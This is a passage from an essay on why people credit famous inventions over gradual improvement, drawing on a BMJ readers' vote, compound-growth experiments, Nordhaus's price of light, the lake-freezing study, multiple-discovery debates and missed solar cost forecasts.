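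The railway case illustrates how easily people can overlook substitutes. The canals that Americans would have built without railways never existed, so they have no names or stories, and a historian has to work them out from maps and freight prices. Although the case is about a technology, its evidence concerns what railways did, not how people judge them. It also doesn't isolate a breakthrough, because the railways of 1890 included more than half a century of improvements to rails, engines and scheduling.

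### A vote on medical milestones

If people always favoured single inventions, clean water and sewers should lose to antibiotics in a popular vote. In January 2007 they won. BMJ (2007) asked readers to choose the most important medical advance since 1840, the year the journal began, and 11,341 people voted. *Medical Milestones* explains that readers had first nominated more than 70 advances, which a panel of editors and advisers cut to 15. CBS News' *Greatest Medical Advance* lists the votes for each. The top seven were:

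| Advance | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sanitation | 1,795 | 15.8% |
| Antibiotics | 1,642 | 14.5% |
| Anaesthesia | 1,574 | 13.9% |
| Vaccines | 1,337 | 11.8% |
| Structure of DNA | 1,000 | 8.8% |
| Germ theory | 843 | 7.4% |
| Contraceptive pill | 842 | 7.4% |

Sanitation's benefits came mostly from decades of building and adoption, yet voters ranked it ahead of antibiotics and gave it more than twice as many votes as the pill. This is evidence against a strong form of visibility bias, in which people can't appreciate anything without a single inventor. The ranking also fits the historical record, since most of the fall in American deaths from infectious disease came before antibiotics.

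However, sanitation won by only 153 votes, and 84% of voters chose something else. Each person had one vote, so we can't tell whether those who chose antibiotics thought sanitation was almost as important or hardly mattered at all. The BMJ also linked sanitation to one person. Its announcement credited the work of Edwin Chadwick, a lawyer who campaigned for piped water and sewers, and its timeline gave the date of his report, 1842. Some people may have voted for Chadwick's idea much as others voted for Fleming's discovery.

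The list made diffuse improvement hard to choose. In the same collection, Jeffrey Koplan compared the 15 candidates with the ten great public health achievements that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had chosen a few years earlier. Five of the ten were missing from the candidates, including safer workplaces, safer roads and better food. Injuries to American miners, railway workers and factory workers fell by 90% between 1933 and 1997, but safer workplaces were not an option for voters. Readers of the published result see no sign of these omissions, as with the missing branches in the car diagram.

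It isn't clear how well informed the voters were. CBS News describes them as mainly doctors, but according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Imaging trails pain and germ fighters in medical achievements poll* (2007), 29% were doctors, 22% were members of the public and 14% were students. UPI's *Flushing toilet takes medical prize* (2007), citing The Times, reports that medical professionals put anaesthesia first, so sanitation may have won because of everyone else's votes. Specialists also tended to vote for their own field, with anaesthetists choosing anaesthesia and radiologists choosing medical imaging. Availability would predict this, because people easily recall examples from their own work, but professional loyalty would have the same effect. Some voters may also have read Watts's essay, *Let's pension off the "major breakthrough"* (2007), which appeared the day before voting opened and argued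 that knowledge builds up gradually.

Sanitation may not have been the right answer. Johan Mackenbach, who wrote the essay in its favour, admitted that historical studies of its effect on deaths had produced conflicting results. In the Netherlands, the decline in deaths from diarrhoea and dysentery accounted for only 12% of the fall in mortality between 1901 and 1970. He thought the best evidence came from poor countries today, where better water and sanitation cut illness and deaths from diarrhoea among children by about a fifth. The right answer also depends on what voters meant by "important". Godlee suggested that vaccines might win on lives saved and the pill on its consequences for society, while someone who voted for anaesthesia was probably thinking about pain.

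Two other surveys show how much the question matters. Medical imaging came ninth in the BMJ vote, with 4%. But when researchers asked 225 American specialists in internal medicine in 2001 which of 30 innovations their patients would suffer most from losing, MRI and CT scans came first, according to Diagnostic Imaging. That question is about counterfactual contribution, which may be why the answer changed, although the voters and the list were different too. In 2010, the Royal College of Physicians of Edinburgh asked its members to rank the most important medical developments of the previous fifty years (RCPE, 2010). They chose antibiotics, which doctors had been using since the 1940s. The college explained that the use and further development of antibiotics had only really taken off in the 1960s. If its members reasoned the same way, they were using the name of a famous breakthrough to credit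 decades of improvement and adoption.

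## Why gradual improvement goes unnoticed

People may overlook gradual improvement even when there is no famous invention to credit instead. A driver whose cars have used slightly less fuel every year may think that cars haven't changed. There are at least four possible causes. Each step may be too small to notice, and people underestimate what many small steps add up to. They also get used to what they have, and official statistics miss many gains in quality. Most of the experiments use things like pollution, savings and coloured dots, so applying their results to technology takes some guesswork.

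### Steps too small to notice

Suppose each year's cars use 1% less fuel than the previous year's. One car's fuel use can vary by 10% with traffic and weather, so a driver can't notice a 1% improvement. After 20 years the saving reaches 18%, but few drivers will remember exactly how far a tank used to take them. A manufacturer that tests hundreds of cars could detect the 1%, so the people who know about small improvements tend to be those whose job is to measure them.

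In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues describe a survey in which many Floridians failed to detect five-year rises in temperature. Personal beliefs and party loyalties influenced their views of the risk more than temperatures did. Someone convinced that technology has stalled might likewise see nothing from year to year that changes their mind. But gradual progress in technology is probably easier to notice than warming, because temperatures often fall from one year to the next, while a technology's performance seldom does.

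### Underestimating compound growth

Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, define exponential growth bias as the tendency to treat compound growth as a straight line when judging it by intuition. Wagenaar and Sagaria demonstrated the problem in 1975. They showed people the first few values in a series of pollution figures and asked them to continue it. The series nearly tripled every year, and 90% of people guessed less than half the correct value. According to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, the guesses fitted a simple rule:

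guessed value ≈ starting value × (1 + growth rate)^(β × years)

Someone who guesses correctly has a β of 1. In 1975, β was typically below 0.2, as if people had allowed for less than two years of growth in every ten.

Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, tested slower growth. In March 2020 they asked 227 students at Swiss universities, mostly in subjects such as law and medicine, to imagine a country with 974 cases of an infectious disease. If cases grow by 26% a day, the number after 30 days is

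974 × 1.26³⁰ ≈ 999,000

The median guess was 15,000, a number that the disease would have reached in about 12 days. Other questions used a lower growth rate or gave the doubling time instead:

| Description of growth | True number after 30 days | Median guess | Guessed too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | 999,253 | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubles every 3 days | 997,376 | 256,000 | 67% |
| 9% a day | 12,923 | 5,000 | 65% |
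| Doubles every 8 days | 13,105 | 15,000 | 41% |

People estimated growth much better when it was described by its doubling time. They may judge progress in computer chips better than progress in most technologies because engineers often describe it as a doubling every couple of years. Knowing about the bias helped much less. More than 80% of the students thought that most other participants had guessed too low.

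Economic growth is closer to technical progress than disease is. In *How laypeople and experts misperceive the effect of economic growth*, Christandl and Fetchenhauer (2009) asked how much national income would rise in 25 years if it grew by 5% a year. The answer is 239%. Econlib (2009) quotes their finding that about 90% of participants guessed too low, and that only 10 to 15% gave an answer between half and double the true value. At least seven in ten must therefore have guessed a rise below 120%. Adding 5% twenty-five times without compounding gives 125%, so most people guessed less than even that. Experts also underestimated growth, though by less. A writer at Mother Jones (2009) guessed too high, at 300%, after misremembering the doubling time as 12 years instead of 14.

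Econlib objects that people might have done just as badly if the question had been about algae, in which case the study shows that they are bad at arithmetic, not that they are pessimistic about the economy. This seems right, but a general weakness with compound growth would still hide technical progress. We can estimate how much by returning to the machine that gained 50% from a breakthrough and then 3% a year for 30 years. Suppose that someone judges the jump correctly but misjudges the small improvements:

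| How they judge 30 years at 3% | Apparent gain from small improvements | Breakthrough's apparent logarithmic share |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly | × 2.43 | 31% |
| By adding 3% thirty times | × 1.90 | 39% |
| With β of 0.63, as in the 9% disease question | × 1.75 | 42% |
| With β of 0.2, as in 1975 | × 1.19 | 70% |

The 70% figure is probably too high for technology, because Wagenaar and Sagaria's series grew far faster than most technologies do. The answers about national income imply a β below about 0.64 for most people, so 42% or somewhat more is a better guess. At that level, exponential growth bias would make people overrate the breakthrough, but wouldn't by itself make them credit it with most of the progress.

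People may underestimate compound growth even when they have a calculator. In *Misunderstanding Savings Growth*, McKenzie and Liersch asked 99 students how much they would have after saving $400 a month for 40 years at 10% interest. The correct answer is about $2.4 million. The median guess was $223,000 without a calculator and $211,200 with one. Most students with calculators had added up the deposits and then added 10% once.

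Stango and Zinman linked a similar error to worse financial decisions. They used surveys that asked people what it would cost to repay a $1,000 purchase in 12 monthly instalments, and what interest rate that implied. Someone who answers $1,200 may think the rate is 20%, but it is about 35%, because the debt shrinks every month. About 98% of people gave too low a rate, and households with larger errors borrowed more and saved less. McKenzie and Liersch point out that people may just have forgotten that the debt shrinks, which isn't a mistake about compounding. The survey is therefore less relevant to technology than the questions about growth are.

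Errors are also much smaller for series that fall, according to *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*. Engineers often report progress as a falling cost, as in a learning curve, so people who see it that way may underrate it less. Nearly all these experiments asked for a prediction or a calculation, and someone who can compare an old phone with a new one doesn't need to make either. Exponential growth bias probably matters most for forecasts and for periods of history that people know only through growth rates.

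### Getting used to improvement

Even someone who lived through the whole improvement may change the standard they judge it by. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) showed people dots ranging from blue to purple and asked them which were blue. When blue dots became rare, people began to call some purple dots blue. When threatening faces became rare, people saw neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical requests became rare, they saw innocuous ones as unethical. The effect persisted even when the researchers warned people about it or paid them to resist it.

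Something similar could happen with faults in technology. Once crashes become rare, someone whose computer used to crash every day may start to complain about programs that freeze for ten seconds. If they call both "problems", the number of problems may hardly fall, even though the computer has become far more reliable.

But rarity can also have the opposite effect. When people search a picture for a target in experiments, they are usually more likely to miss it if targets are rare, as Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) explain. Which effect occurs seems to depend critically on whether people receive feedback on their answers. Computer users are probably more like the people judging dots, since nobody tells them whether a machine is actually slow. Still, sorting dots in one session is very different from living with a technology for decades.

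People can also change what they compare the present with. The Daily Climate's *New study finds simple visuals can cut through climate change apathy* uses the term "shifting baselines" for the way people come to see gradual environmental change as normal. The baseline, the earlier state used for comparison, can shift because people forget what things used to be like or because younger people never knew. If a machine improves by 3% a year and its owner always compares it with the machine of five years ago, it will never seem more than 16% better, although its performance more than doubles in 30 years. Showing the owner the original machine might correct this mistake, but it is less clear that such a reminder would stop someone from widening their idea of a "problem".

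Adaptation should hide breakthroughs too. Few people are amazed by electric light every evening, yet electricity came first in Gallup's polls. People who never lived without it still know there was a time before it and can easily recall the contrast. Hardly anyone has heard how dim or short-lived the early bulbs were. Adaptation may therefore hide breakthroughs less than later improvements mainly because history lessons teach what life was like before a breakthrough, but not how poor the early versions were.

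### The price of light

Official statistics could correct these errors if they recorded quality well, but they often don't. *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (Nordhaus, 1994) estimates the price of light itself, instead of the prices of candles, lamps and bulbs, back to Babylonian times. Our World in Data's *Hours of work required to produce 1,000 lumen-hours* (2019) presents his results as the working time needed to obtain 1,000 lumen-hours of light, roughly what a bright household bulb gives in an hour. Nordhaus found that traditional price indexes had overstated the growth in the price of light since about 1800 by a factor of 900 to 1,600. If an index showed no change in price over that period, the true price had fallen to about a thousandth of what it was.

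A price index can go badly wrong if it tracks the price of a product and ignores what the product does. Suppose a $1 candle gives 100 lumen-hours of light, and a new lamp gives 1,000 lumen-hours from $1 of oil. The price of 1,000 lumen-hours has fallen from $10 to $1. But an index that tracks the price of candles until people switch, and the price of lamp oil afterward, shows no fall, because neither price has changed. After three such tenfold improvements, the index would have missed a thousandfold fall in the price of light.

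The error averages a little under 4% a year from 1800 to 1992, when Nordhaus's data end. That might not look alarming in any single year, but over two centuries it hides nearly all the improvement in lighting.

Someone who relied on the price index alone would underrate the light bulb as well as the gradual improvements in lighting. But people know about the bulb from other sources and can allow for it, while they have no such reminder of the improvements to lamps and bulbs that followed. Most people never look at a price index, so the error probably affects them indirectly, when economists or journalists use the figures to say how much better off people are. Light may also be an extreme case, and Nordhaus concludes only that growth in real wages and output may have been significantly understated.

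A thousandfold fall in the price of light is a good measure of progress in lighting, but it doesn't show well how much better off people are. If a family spends 5% of its income on light and the price falls by 99.9%, buying the same amount as before saves it almost 5% of its income. The family will probably use more light, but lighting a second room is worth less than lighting the first, and leaving a lamp on in an empty room is worth nothing, although it uses just as many lumen-hours. Similarly, a phone camera may record more detail than its owner will ever look at. Someone who isn't impressed by the latest camera may have noticed the improvement and decided that it doesn't matter.

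### Frozen lakes and rising temperatures

*Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Nature Human Behaviour, 2025) reports the experiment that comes closest to directly testing whether people undervalue gradual change. Liu and colleagues told 799 Americans about a fictional town with cold winters and a lake where people skated. Some saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, while others saw a graph of whether the lake had frozen each year. The researchers made the two trends equally strong.

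On a ten-point scale, people who saw the lake graph rated the effect of climate change on the town at 7.5, compared with 6.6 for people who saw the temperatures. They also thought the temperature had changed more (7.3 compared with 6.6), although they hadn't seen any temperatures. Adding a trend line to the temperature graph didn't remove the difference in perceived impact. With data from five real lakes, the ratings were 7.8 and 6.7.

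A second experiment suggests a reason. Liu and colleagues asked another 398 people whether they could see a point where the pattern changed. The underlying trend was steady, so there was no such point, but 73% of those with the lake graph thought they saw one, compared with 56% of those with the temperature graph. In both groups, people who saw a sudden change thought climate change had affected the town more.

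The researchers then built a statistical model to look for sudden changes. For each year, it works out how well the data fit one average before that year and a different average after it:

probability of a change in year *i* ∝ probability of the earlier data given the old average × probability of the later data given the new average

The model produced the same illusion. It can treat a slightly warmer winter as normal variation between winters, so it can miss a slow rise in temperature. But a lake either freezes or doesn't, and when ice-free winters become common, the model infers that the chance of freezing has changed and tends to settle on a date for the change. When Liu and colleagues set the model to assume less variation in temperature than there really was, it became more confident about dates for temperature changes too. The illusion may therefore come from reasonable inference applied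 to yes-or-no data rather than from carelessness.

Technological firsts are also yes-or-no data. Aircraft range increased gradually, but the first non-stop Atlantic flight marks that increase as a change from no to yes. If the lake result also applies to technology, people who learn about aviation from a list of firsts will think progress was more sudden than it was, and may give too much credit to the people flying at the time.

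The results of the lake experiment may not carry over to technology. A lake can freeze again after an ice-free winter, while a technological first happens only once. People may also react differently to losing something they enjoy, such as skating, than to gaining a new machine. When Liu and colleagues replaced "froze" with the less emotional "below 29°F", the wording made some difference when the trend was unclear, but not when it was obvious. Participants also saw 80 years of data at once, so they didn't have to notice a change while living through it, and they were not asked to give anyone credit.

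The ratings have no correct answer, so we can't tell whether people with the temperature graph saw too little change or people with the lake graph saw too much. Rachit Dubey, one of the researchers, told Grist that "We are not hoodwinking people", and both graphs do show the same warming. But most people who saw the lake graph also reported a sudden shift that wasn't there. People who saw only the temperatures still gave a rating of 6.6 out of 10, so they hadn't missed the trend. For technology, this could mean that people exaggerate breakthroughs while judging gradual progress fairly well.

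### Whether people notice better phones

People probably do notice gradual gains that affect their daily lives. Most people would say, for example, that phones have improved a great deal. This is partly because buyers get several small improvements at once when they replace a product. If phones get 20% better each year and someone buys a new one every four years, each new phone is about twice as good as the last.

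Many small improvements happen where customers can't see them. A patient who received penicillin in 1949 had no reason to think about the mould or the tanks that had made it cheap. *Efficiency neglect* reports six studies in which people thinking about population growth focused on the extra demand and overlooked improvements in production, so they believed that the real costs of some familiar consumer goods were rising when they were falling. A prompt from the researchers made them less pessimistic. Even someone who uses a phone every day can't tell from using it whether it got faster because of one new chip design or hundreds of small changes in the factory.

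## How news, prizes, patents and history books reward single inventions

People can recall only the stories they have come across, and newspapers, prize committees, patent offices and historians help decide which ones reach them. All four have practical reasons to prefer an invention with a name and a date, even when nobody is trying to mislead.

### News

A news story needs something that has happened since the last edition. Suppose solar panels get 10% cheaper every year. After seven years they cost less than half as much, but the price falls by only about 0.03% on an average day, which is too little to report. Editors can report the trend when a statistics office publishes new figures or a total passes a round number, because that gives the trend a date. An invention usually already has a date and someone to interview.

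Many science stories start as press releases, written to attract journalists' attention. Since 2012 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has given "breakthrough" status to some drugs for serious illnesses when early evidence suggests a substantial improvement on existing treatments. Every FDA press release announcing the approval of such a drug used the word "breakthrough", and almost half used "promising", according to AJMC's *Dissecting the Patient Perception of FDA's Breakthrough Designation*. The FDA was repeating its own official label, so these figures don't show how common the word is in science news generally. But a reader who doesn't know the official definition will probably take the label as ordinary praise.

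### Prizes and patents

Alfred Nobel's will offered the chemistry prize for the most important "discovery or improvement", so gradual progress could qualify. The larger obstacle to rewarding it is the rule that no more than three people can share a prize. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton writes in *The Surprising Nature of Scientific Genius* that so many scientists may contribute to a discovery that the Nobel committee can find it impossible to choose three.

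The integrated circuit, a whole electrical circuit on one piece of silicon, shows what such a rule leaves out. Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce invented it independently within a few months of each other, according to the legal scholar Mark Lemley's *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2011). Noyce thought that someone else would soon have invented it if his company hadn't. Kilby received a Nobel Prize in 2000, but Noyce was ineligible because he had died ten years earlier. After the invention, thousands of engineers spent decades fitting more components onto each chip. Their work made computers enormously more powerful, but it would be hard to pick three of them for a prize.

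Patents cover far more small steps than prizes do. The US Patent Office granted 219,614 patents in 2010, and even Alexander Graham Bell described his telephone as an "improvement in telegraphy". But to be patented, an invention must be new, useful and not obvious to people who work in the field, and American law requires the applicant to name individual inventors. Patents therefore leave out routine adjustments and skill in running a plant, as well as anything a company prefers to keep secret.

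The law also gives inventors a reason to present their work as a radical departure, because courts have interpreted "pioneering" patents more broadly than others. In 1910, an American judge ruled that the Wright brothers' patent deserved this broader reading. The brothers steered their aeroplane by warping its wings, but they successfully used the patent against Glenn Curtiss, whose planes had movable wing sections instead.

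### Whether inventors act alone

According to the heroic theory of invention, progress depends on exceptional individuals who see what nobody else could. The main evidence against it is multiple discovery, in which several people find the same thing independently. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 cases. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that discoveries become almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are working on the problem.

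In a 1961 paper quoted in the University of Turku's *Classics in Historiography of Science*, Merton had gone further and proposed that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", including those that only one person seems to have made. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish. Many of Cavendish's findings were still unknown when he died, and other scientists later made the same discoveries. The proposal is hard to test because others stop looking for a discovery once someone publishes it, so we seldom learn whether they would have succeeded.

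Genius still matters. Merton thought that one great scientist was equivalent to many lesser ones. Without Isaac Newton, others would eventually have made his discoveries, but it would have taken several people and probably more time.

Lemley made a similar case about technology, using the histories of 33 inventions. Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day as Alexander Graham Bell. Thomas Edison found a bamboo fibre that worked better as a filament in the light bulb, which others had already developed. Lemley found few exceptions, and most of them, such as penicillin, began with an accident. The main deliberate one was the photocopier, which Chester Carlson invented alone when nobody else was close to doing so.

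John Howells and Ron Katznelson defended the pioneers in *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (IPWatchdog, 2011). They pointed out that bulbs before Edison's burned for only a few hours, while his invention led to bulbs that lasted a hundred times as long. They also argued that the Wrights were able to fly because of what Lemley called a particular improvement to flying machines. Curtiss, whom Lemley had described as a rival in the race to fly, first approached the brothers in 1906 to sell them motors, more than two years after their first flight.

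Lemley replied in *Lemley Responds* (2011) that his critics had examined only four of his 33 inventions and largely agreed with him about two, the steam engine and the car. He added that they had ignored Joseph Swan's competing light bulb in England. He accepted that Edison's and the Wrights' contributions were important, but called them incremental.

Much of this dispute is about what counts as an invention. If a large jump in performance counts as a breakthrough, a bulb that lasts a hundred times longer is one, even if the only new idea was a better filament. Swan's work suggests that people would probably have had such a bulb without Edison, but that is a separate question.

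A better objection, from the patent blog IPBiz's *Do simultanous inventors benefit society equally?* (2016), is that "simultaneous" inventions may not be interchangeable. Lemley's own history of the film projector supports this. In his account, Edison's machine ran the film continuously, so the audience saw a blur. Francis Jenkins built a similar machine that paused on each picture, and the film industry adopted his design. Someone who counted the two machines as one invention would overlook the pause that prevented the blur.

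### How often someone else would have done it

A list of 150 cases proves that multiple discovery happens, but not that it is common. Howells and Katznelson argued that it is extremely rare, because the Patent Office seldom found two applicants claiming the same invention. According to the economist Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?*, the office made 1,329 decisions in such disputes between 1998 and 2014, equivalent to about 0.02% of successful applications. This figure probably underestimates how often people have the same idea, since an inventor who learns that a rival has already patented it may never apply.

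Scientific papers give higher figures. Structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, normally submit their results to a shared database before publication, so researchers can see nearly all the finished work in the field. More than one team had independently worked on 2.9% of the proteins. A survey of scientists in 1966 implies a similar figure of about 2.5% per project.

Clancy reconciles these low rates with the impressive lists by suggesting that important ideas attract more rivals. In structural biology, papers on proteins that several teams had studied received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the others. To see how much this could matter, suppose that an ordinary idea has a 2.5% chance each year that someone else will publish it, and an important one has a 10% chance. The chance that nobody else does so in 20 years is then

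ordinary idea: 0.975²⁰ ≈ 0.60
important idea: 0.90²⁰ ≈ 0.12

Clancy chose the 10% as an illustration and did not measure it, and the real chance may change over time. But if he is roughly right, the most famous inventors were often among the easiest to replace. This is less likely to be true of people who made discoveries whose importance nobody could foresee. Penicillin was closer to that kind of discovery in 1928, when hardly anyone was looking for it.

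Isolation can also keep people from finding a useful idea twice. During the Cold War, American and Soviet mathematicians had little contact. Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When contact improved, he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. Merton's "inevitable" discoveries may therefore take decades if the right people aren't working on them.

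These estimates concern particular ideas, but engineers can sometimes solve the same problem with a different idea. If nobody had found the additive that stopped penicillin tanks from foaming, someone might have redesigned the tanks. So even a small improvement that nobody else was likely to invent may have made little difference to the final result.

### Histories of invention and histories of use

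In *Heroes of Invention* (2007), the historian Christine MacLeod describes how people in seventeenth- and eighteenth-century Britain often suspected inventors of promoting dubious schemes. Inventors later came to be seen as heroes, and the change is clearest in the treatment of James Watt, who died in 1819. In 1824 the prime minister chaired a public meeting to raise money for a monument to him, which went up in Westminster Abbey.

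MacLeod explains this partly by politics. Manufacturers and reformers wanted Britain to honour a hero of peaceful industry alongside its usual generals and aristocrats. Inventors' reputations then became useful in a long debate over whether to abolish patents. Defenders of patents praised the great inventors, while opponents argued that inventions were products of their time and that several people were likely to arrive at them at about the same time. Lemley and his critics later repeated parts of this Victorian debate.

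Steam engines were in use before James Watt was born, and he became famous for making them much more efficient. His fame suggests that people can celebrate an improvement, not just a radical invention, if it is large and they can credit it to someone by name.

In *The Shock of the Old* (2006), the historian David Edgerton argues that many histories of technology are really histories of invention, which concentrate on when something first appeared. A history of use instead describes what people had at the time and how much they relied on it. For example, the German army of the Second World War is famous for its tanks and rockets, but it also depended on hundreds of thousands of horses. Condoms, which the pill had seemed to make old-fashioned, became more important again after AIDS appeared.

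A history of use puts penicillin in the 1940s, when patients could get it, and covers factories, prices and laws. But heavy use doesn't prove a large contribution, because people may have had a good substitute, as Fogel argued about the railways. A history of invention can be accurate and still mislead readers who assume that a technology changed most people's lives soon after its invention.

### Who gains, and what fame is good for

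Credit for a discovery usually goes to whoever made it first, so scientists have strong reasons to care about priority. Merton noticed that biographers often deny that their subjects cared about it. Ernest Jones wrote that Sigmund Freud was "never interested" in priority, but Merton and Elinor Barber identified more than 150 occasions when Freud showed an interest in it. Researchers who need grants also have a reason to promise breakthroughs, because a breakthrough is easier to explain to a funding committee than a small contribution to a long project.

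Firms can use a famous inventor's name to sell a product. According to Lemley, Jenkins's financial backer stole his prototype projector and sold it to a theatre chain, which marketed it as the "Edison Vitascope". Jenkins later recovered some money, but the public still thought Edison had invented it. Journalists also benefit from focusing on one person, because a story about one person's discovery is quicker to write and easier to follow than one about a hundred engineers.

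Some incentives favour drawing attention to earlier work or gradual improvement. Comroe and Dripps emphasised earlier work because they wanted more money for basic research. A company that sells a slightly better product every year has good reason to advertise steady improvement.

There is a reasonable case for giving inventors more fame than they seem to deserve, given that others could have made the same inventions. Carlson used electrostatic forces to develop the photocopier while large companies' laboratories were working on other methods. If people received credit only for safe improvements, fewer might try something so uncertain. Rivals don't make the reward pointless either, because they may have been competing for it. Lemley suggests that fear of losing a race may speed up invention, though he admits that the historical evidence is mixed.

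Competition can also make success more likely. Suppose that five teams each have a 30% chance of solving a problem, and that their chances are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

Only the winners become famous, but the hope of winning may have kept all five teams working. Merton similarly warned governments against treating duplicated research as waste, though he also thought the pressure to be first encouraged secrecy and premature publication.

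Fame is a poor measure of risk. It goes to people who succeed, including some who were lucky, and seldom to those who took the same risk and failed. Wilson Greatbatch developed the pacemaker after picking the wrong component out of a box. He deserves credit for seeing how he could use the mistake, but he didn't choose the component as a deliberate risk.

Single inventions are also useful as summaries. Fleming's discovery of penicillin in 1928 is far easier to remember than the 2,000-plus mutations in an industrial mould. A short history has to leave out nearly everything, so starting with the discovery is sensible if readers understand that most of the work came afterwards.

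### What the stories do to public belief

The best evidence that breakthrough language changes beliefs comes from medicine. *A Randomized Trial Testing US Food and Drug Administration "Breakthrough" Language* (2015) randomly assigned 597 Americans, recruited online, to read one of five descriptions of a drug for advanced lung cancer. The descriptions were based on a real drug that the FDA had approved conditionally because it shrank tumours.

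Live Science reports the results:

| Belief | Facts only | With "promising" or "breakthrough" added |
|---|---|---|
| The drug is "very effective" | 10% | 22–25% |
| The evidence is "strong" | 43% | 57–60% |

Because the researchers assigned the descriptions at random, the added words probably caused the difference. But "promising" had an effect too, so the result may be due to praise in general rather than a special appeal of breakthroughs. The participants also judged only one new drug and didn't compare it with decades of small improvements.

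The researchers also asked people to choose between two drugs for a potentially deadly condition, one described as a "breakthrough" and the other as meeting the breakthrough criteria. According to The Hospitalist, 92% chose the first, although both drugs had met the same criteria. Some may have found the second description harder to understand, which is often why people prefer a single word to a technical description.

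In a second set of experiments, *Light Bulbs or Seeds?*, Kristen Elmore and Myra Luna-Lucero tested how two common metaphors affect people's judgments of ideas. An idea that arrives like a light bulb seems sudden and effortless, while one that grows from a seed seems to need time and care. In the first study, people who read about Alan Turing's invention of a forerunner of the modern computer thought the idea was more exceptional when it was described as a light bulb than as a seed, according to the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (2016).

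The metaphors may also affect whom people see as capable of having ideas. The Association for Psychological Science's *What's the Big Idea?* quotes Elmore and Luna-Lucero's conclusion that crediting ideas to effort may make it easier for people to see women as innovators. If so, stories about sudden inspiration could distort how people divide credit among inventors, as well as between inventions and later improvements.

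Turing's idea was the same in every version, so it is fair to attribute the difference to the wording. But an exceptional idea doesn't necessarily account for a large share of progress. Someone could admire Turing's insight and still think later engineers did the most to make computers useful.

Years of news stories, prize announcements and school lessons could plausibly teach people to overrate single inventions, but these experiments measured reactions to one description. Because people choose what to read, a survey finding that fans of heroic biographies give inventors more credit wouldn't show that the biographies caused this. Researchers could test the idea better by randomly assigning school classes to an invention-centred or a use-centred history of the same technology, then asking the students months later why its performance had improved.

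## How the bias affects technology forecasts

People who give famous inventions too much credit for past progress may also misjudge the future. They may assume that a technology can't improve much without a breakthrough, expect a famous invention to have large effects almost at once, or decide after a few quiet years that progress has stopped. Little research has directly tested whether visibility bias causes these mistakes. But we can compare old forecasts with what happened later, and solar power is a good case because many organisations predicted its cost.

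### Learning curves

Many products get cheaper by a similar percentage each time the total amount ever made doubles. This pattern is a learning curve, also known as Wright's law, and its formula is

C = a·x^(−b)

Here *C* is the cost of one unit, *x* is the number of units made so far, *a* is the cost of the first unit, and *b* determines how quickly the cost falls. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, report that solar panels have become about 20% cheaper with each doubling since the 1970s. A 20% fall means that 2^(−b) = 0.8, so *b* is about 0.32. After ten doublings, the remaining share of the cost is

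0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

The cost has therefore fallen by about 89%, while total production has grown about a thousandfold.

The formula describes only a correlation between production and costs, although its name suggests that costs fall because workers learn from practice. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) explains that production tends to rise along with things that lower costs, such as research, rather than lowering costs directly. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) cites a study of military products in the Second World War, which found that growing production and the passage of time contributed about equally to the fall in costs.

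The rate also depends on what one measures. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), a report from the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), estimates that the cost of complete solar installations worldwide has fallen 34% per doubling, with regional figures from 15% in Brazil to 49% in Europe. At 34%, ten doublings would leave less than 2% of the original cost instead of 11%.

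### Forecasts of solar costs

Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar installations would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from nine teams whose models inform international climate policy. The average projection was a fall of 2.6% a year, and none reached 6%. The cost actually fell 15% a year. A system that cost $100 in 2010 would have cost $77 in 2020 at the average projected rate, but it actually cost about $20.

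Way and colleagues found that cost projections were too high even when they assumed the strongest climate policies and the fastest technical progress. The teams that made them would object that a projection isn't a forecast, since it shows only what follows from certain assumptions, but this objection is weaker when even the most favorable assumptions gave costs that were too high.

People who set out to forecast made similar mistakes. Naam (2020), in *Solar's Future is Insanely Cheap*, found that solar power cost less than a quarter of the International Energy Agency's 2010 prediction and less than half of his own optimistic 2011 prediction. In *A Decade of Transformation*, a video from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, the researcher Ryan Wiser recalls expecting large American solar plants to cost about $2,500 per kilowatt in 2050, but they already cost $1,000 in 2022.

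The modellers knew about learning curves, and many used them, but they often added a "floor", a cost below which solar could never fall, and limits on how fast people could install it. Without such limits, cheaper solar leads to more installations, which make solar cheaper still, and a model may project implausibly fast growth. Actual costs have repeatedly fallen below the floors.

Other forecasters used a reasonable learning rate but expected too little production, according to pv magazine's *The future arrived early* (2025). Suppose a forecaster correctly expects costs to fall 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, but predicts two doublings in a decade when there will be five. The forecast will be a 36% fall, and the actual fall will be 67%. Energy Innovation describes a 2014 forecast for the western United States with this kind of error. Over 15 years, the IEA has also repeatedly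 underestimated the growth of solar installations, according to Woodwell Climate Research Center (2026).

It isn't clear how much of this is visibility bias. Setting a floor means assuming that gradual improvement will soon run out, but modellers chose floors partly to stop their software from giving absurd results. Boston University's *Signs of Hope?* suggests that the US Energy Information Administration's forecasts were low because its analysts were used to a period without dramatic advances in renewable energy and didn't adapt when the market began to change quickly. That explanation is closer to the bias, but the analysts also assumed that governments would keep their existing policies, an assumption unrelated to how people see inventions.

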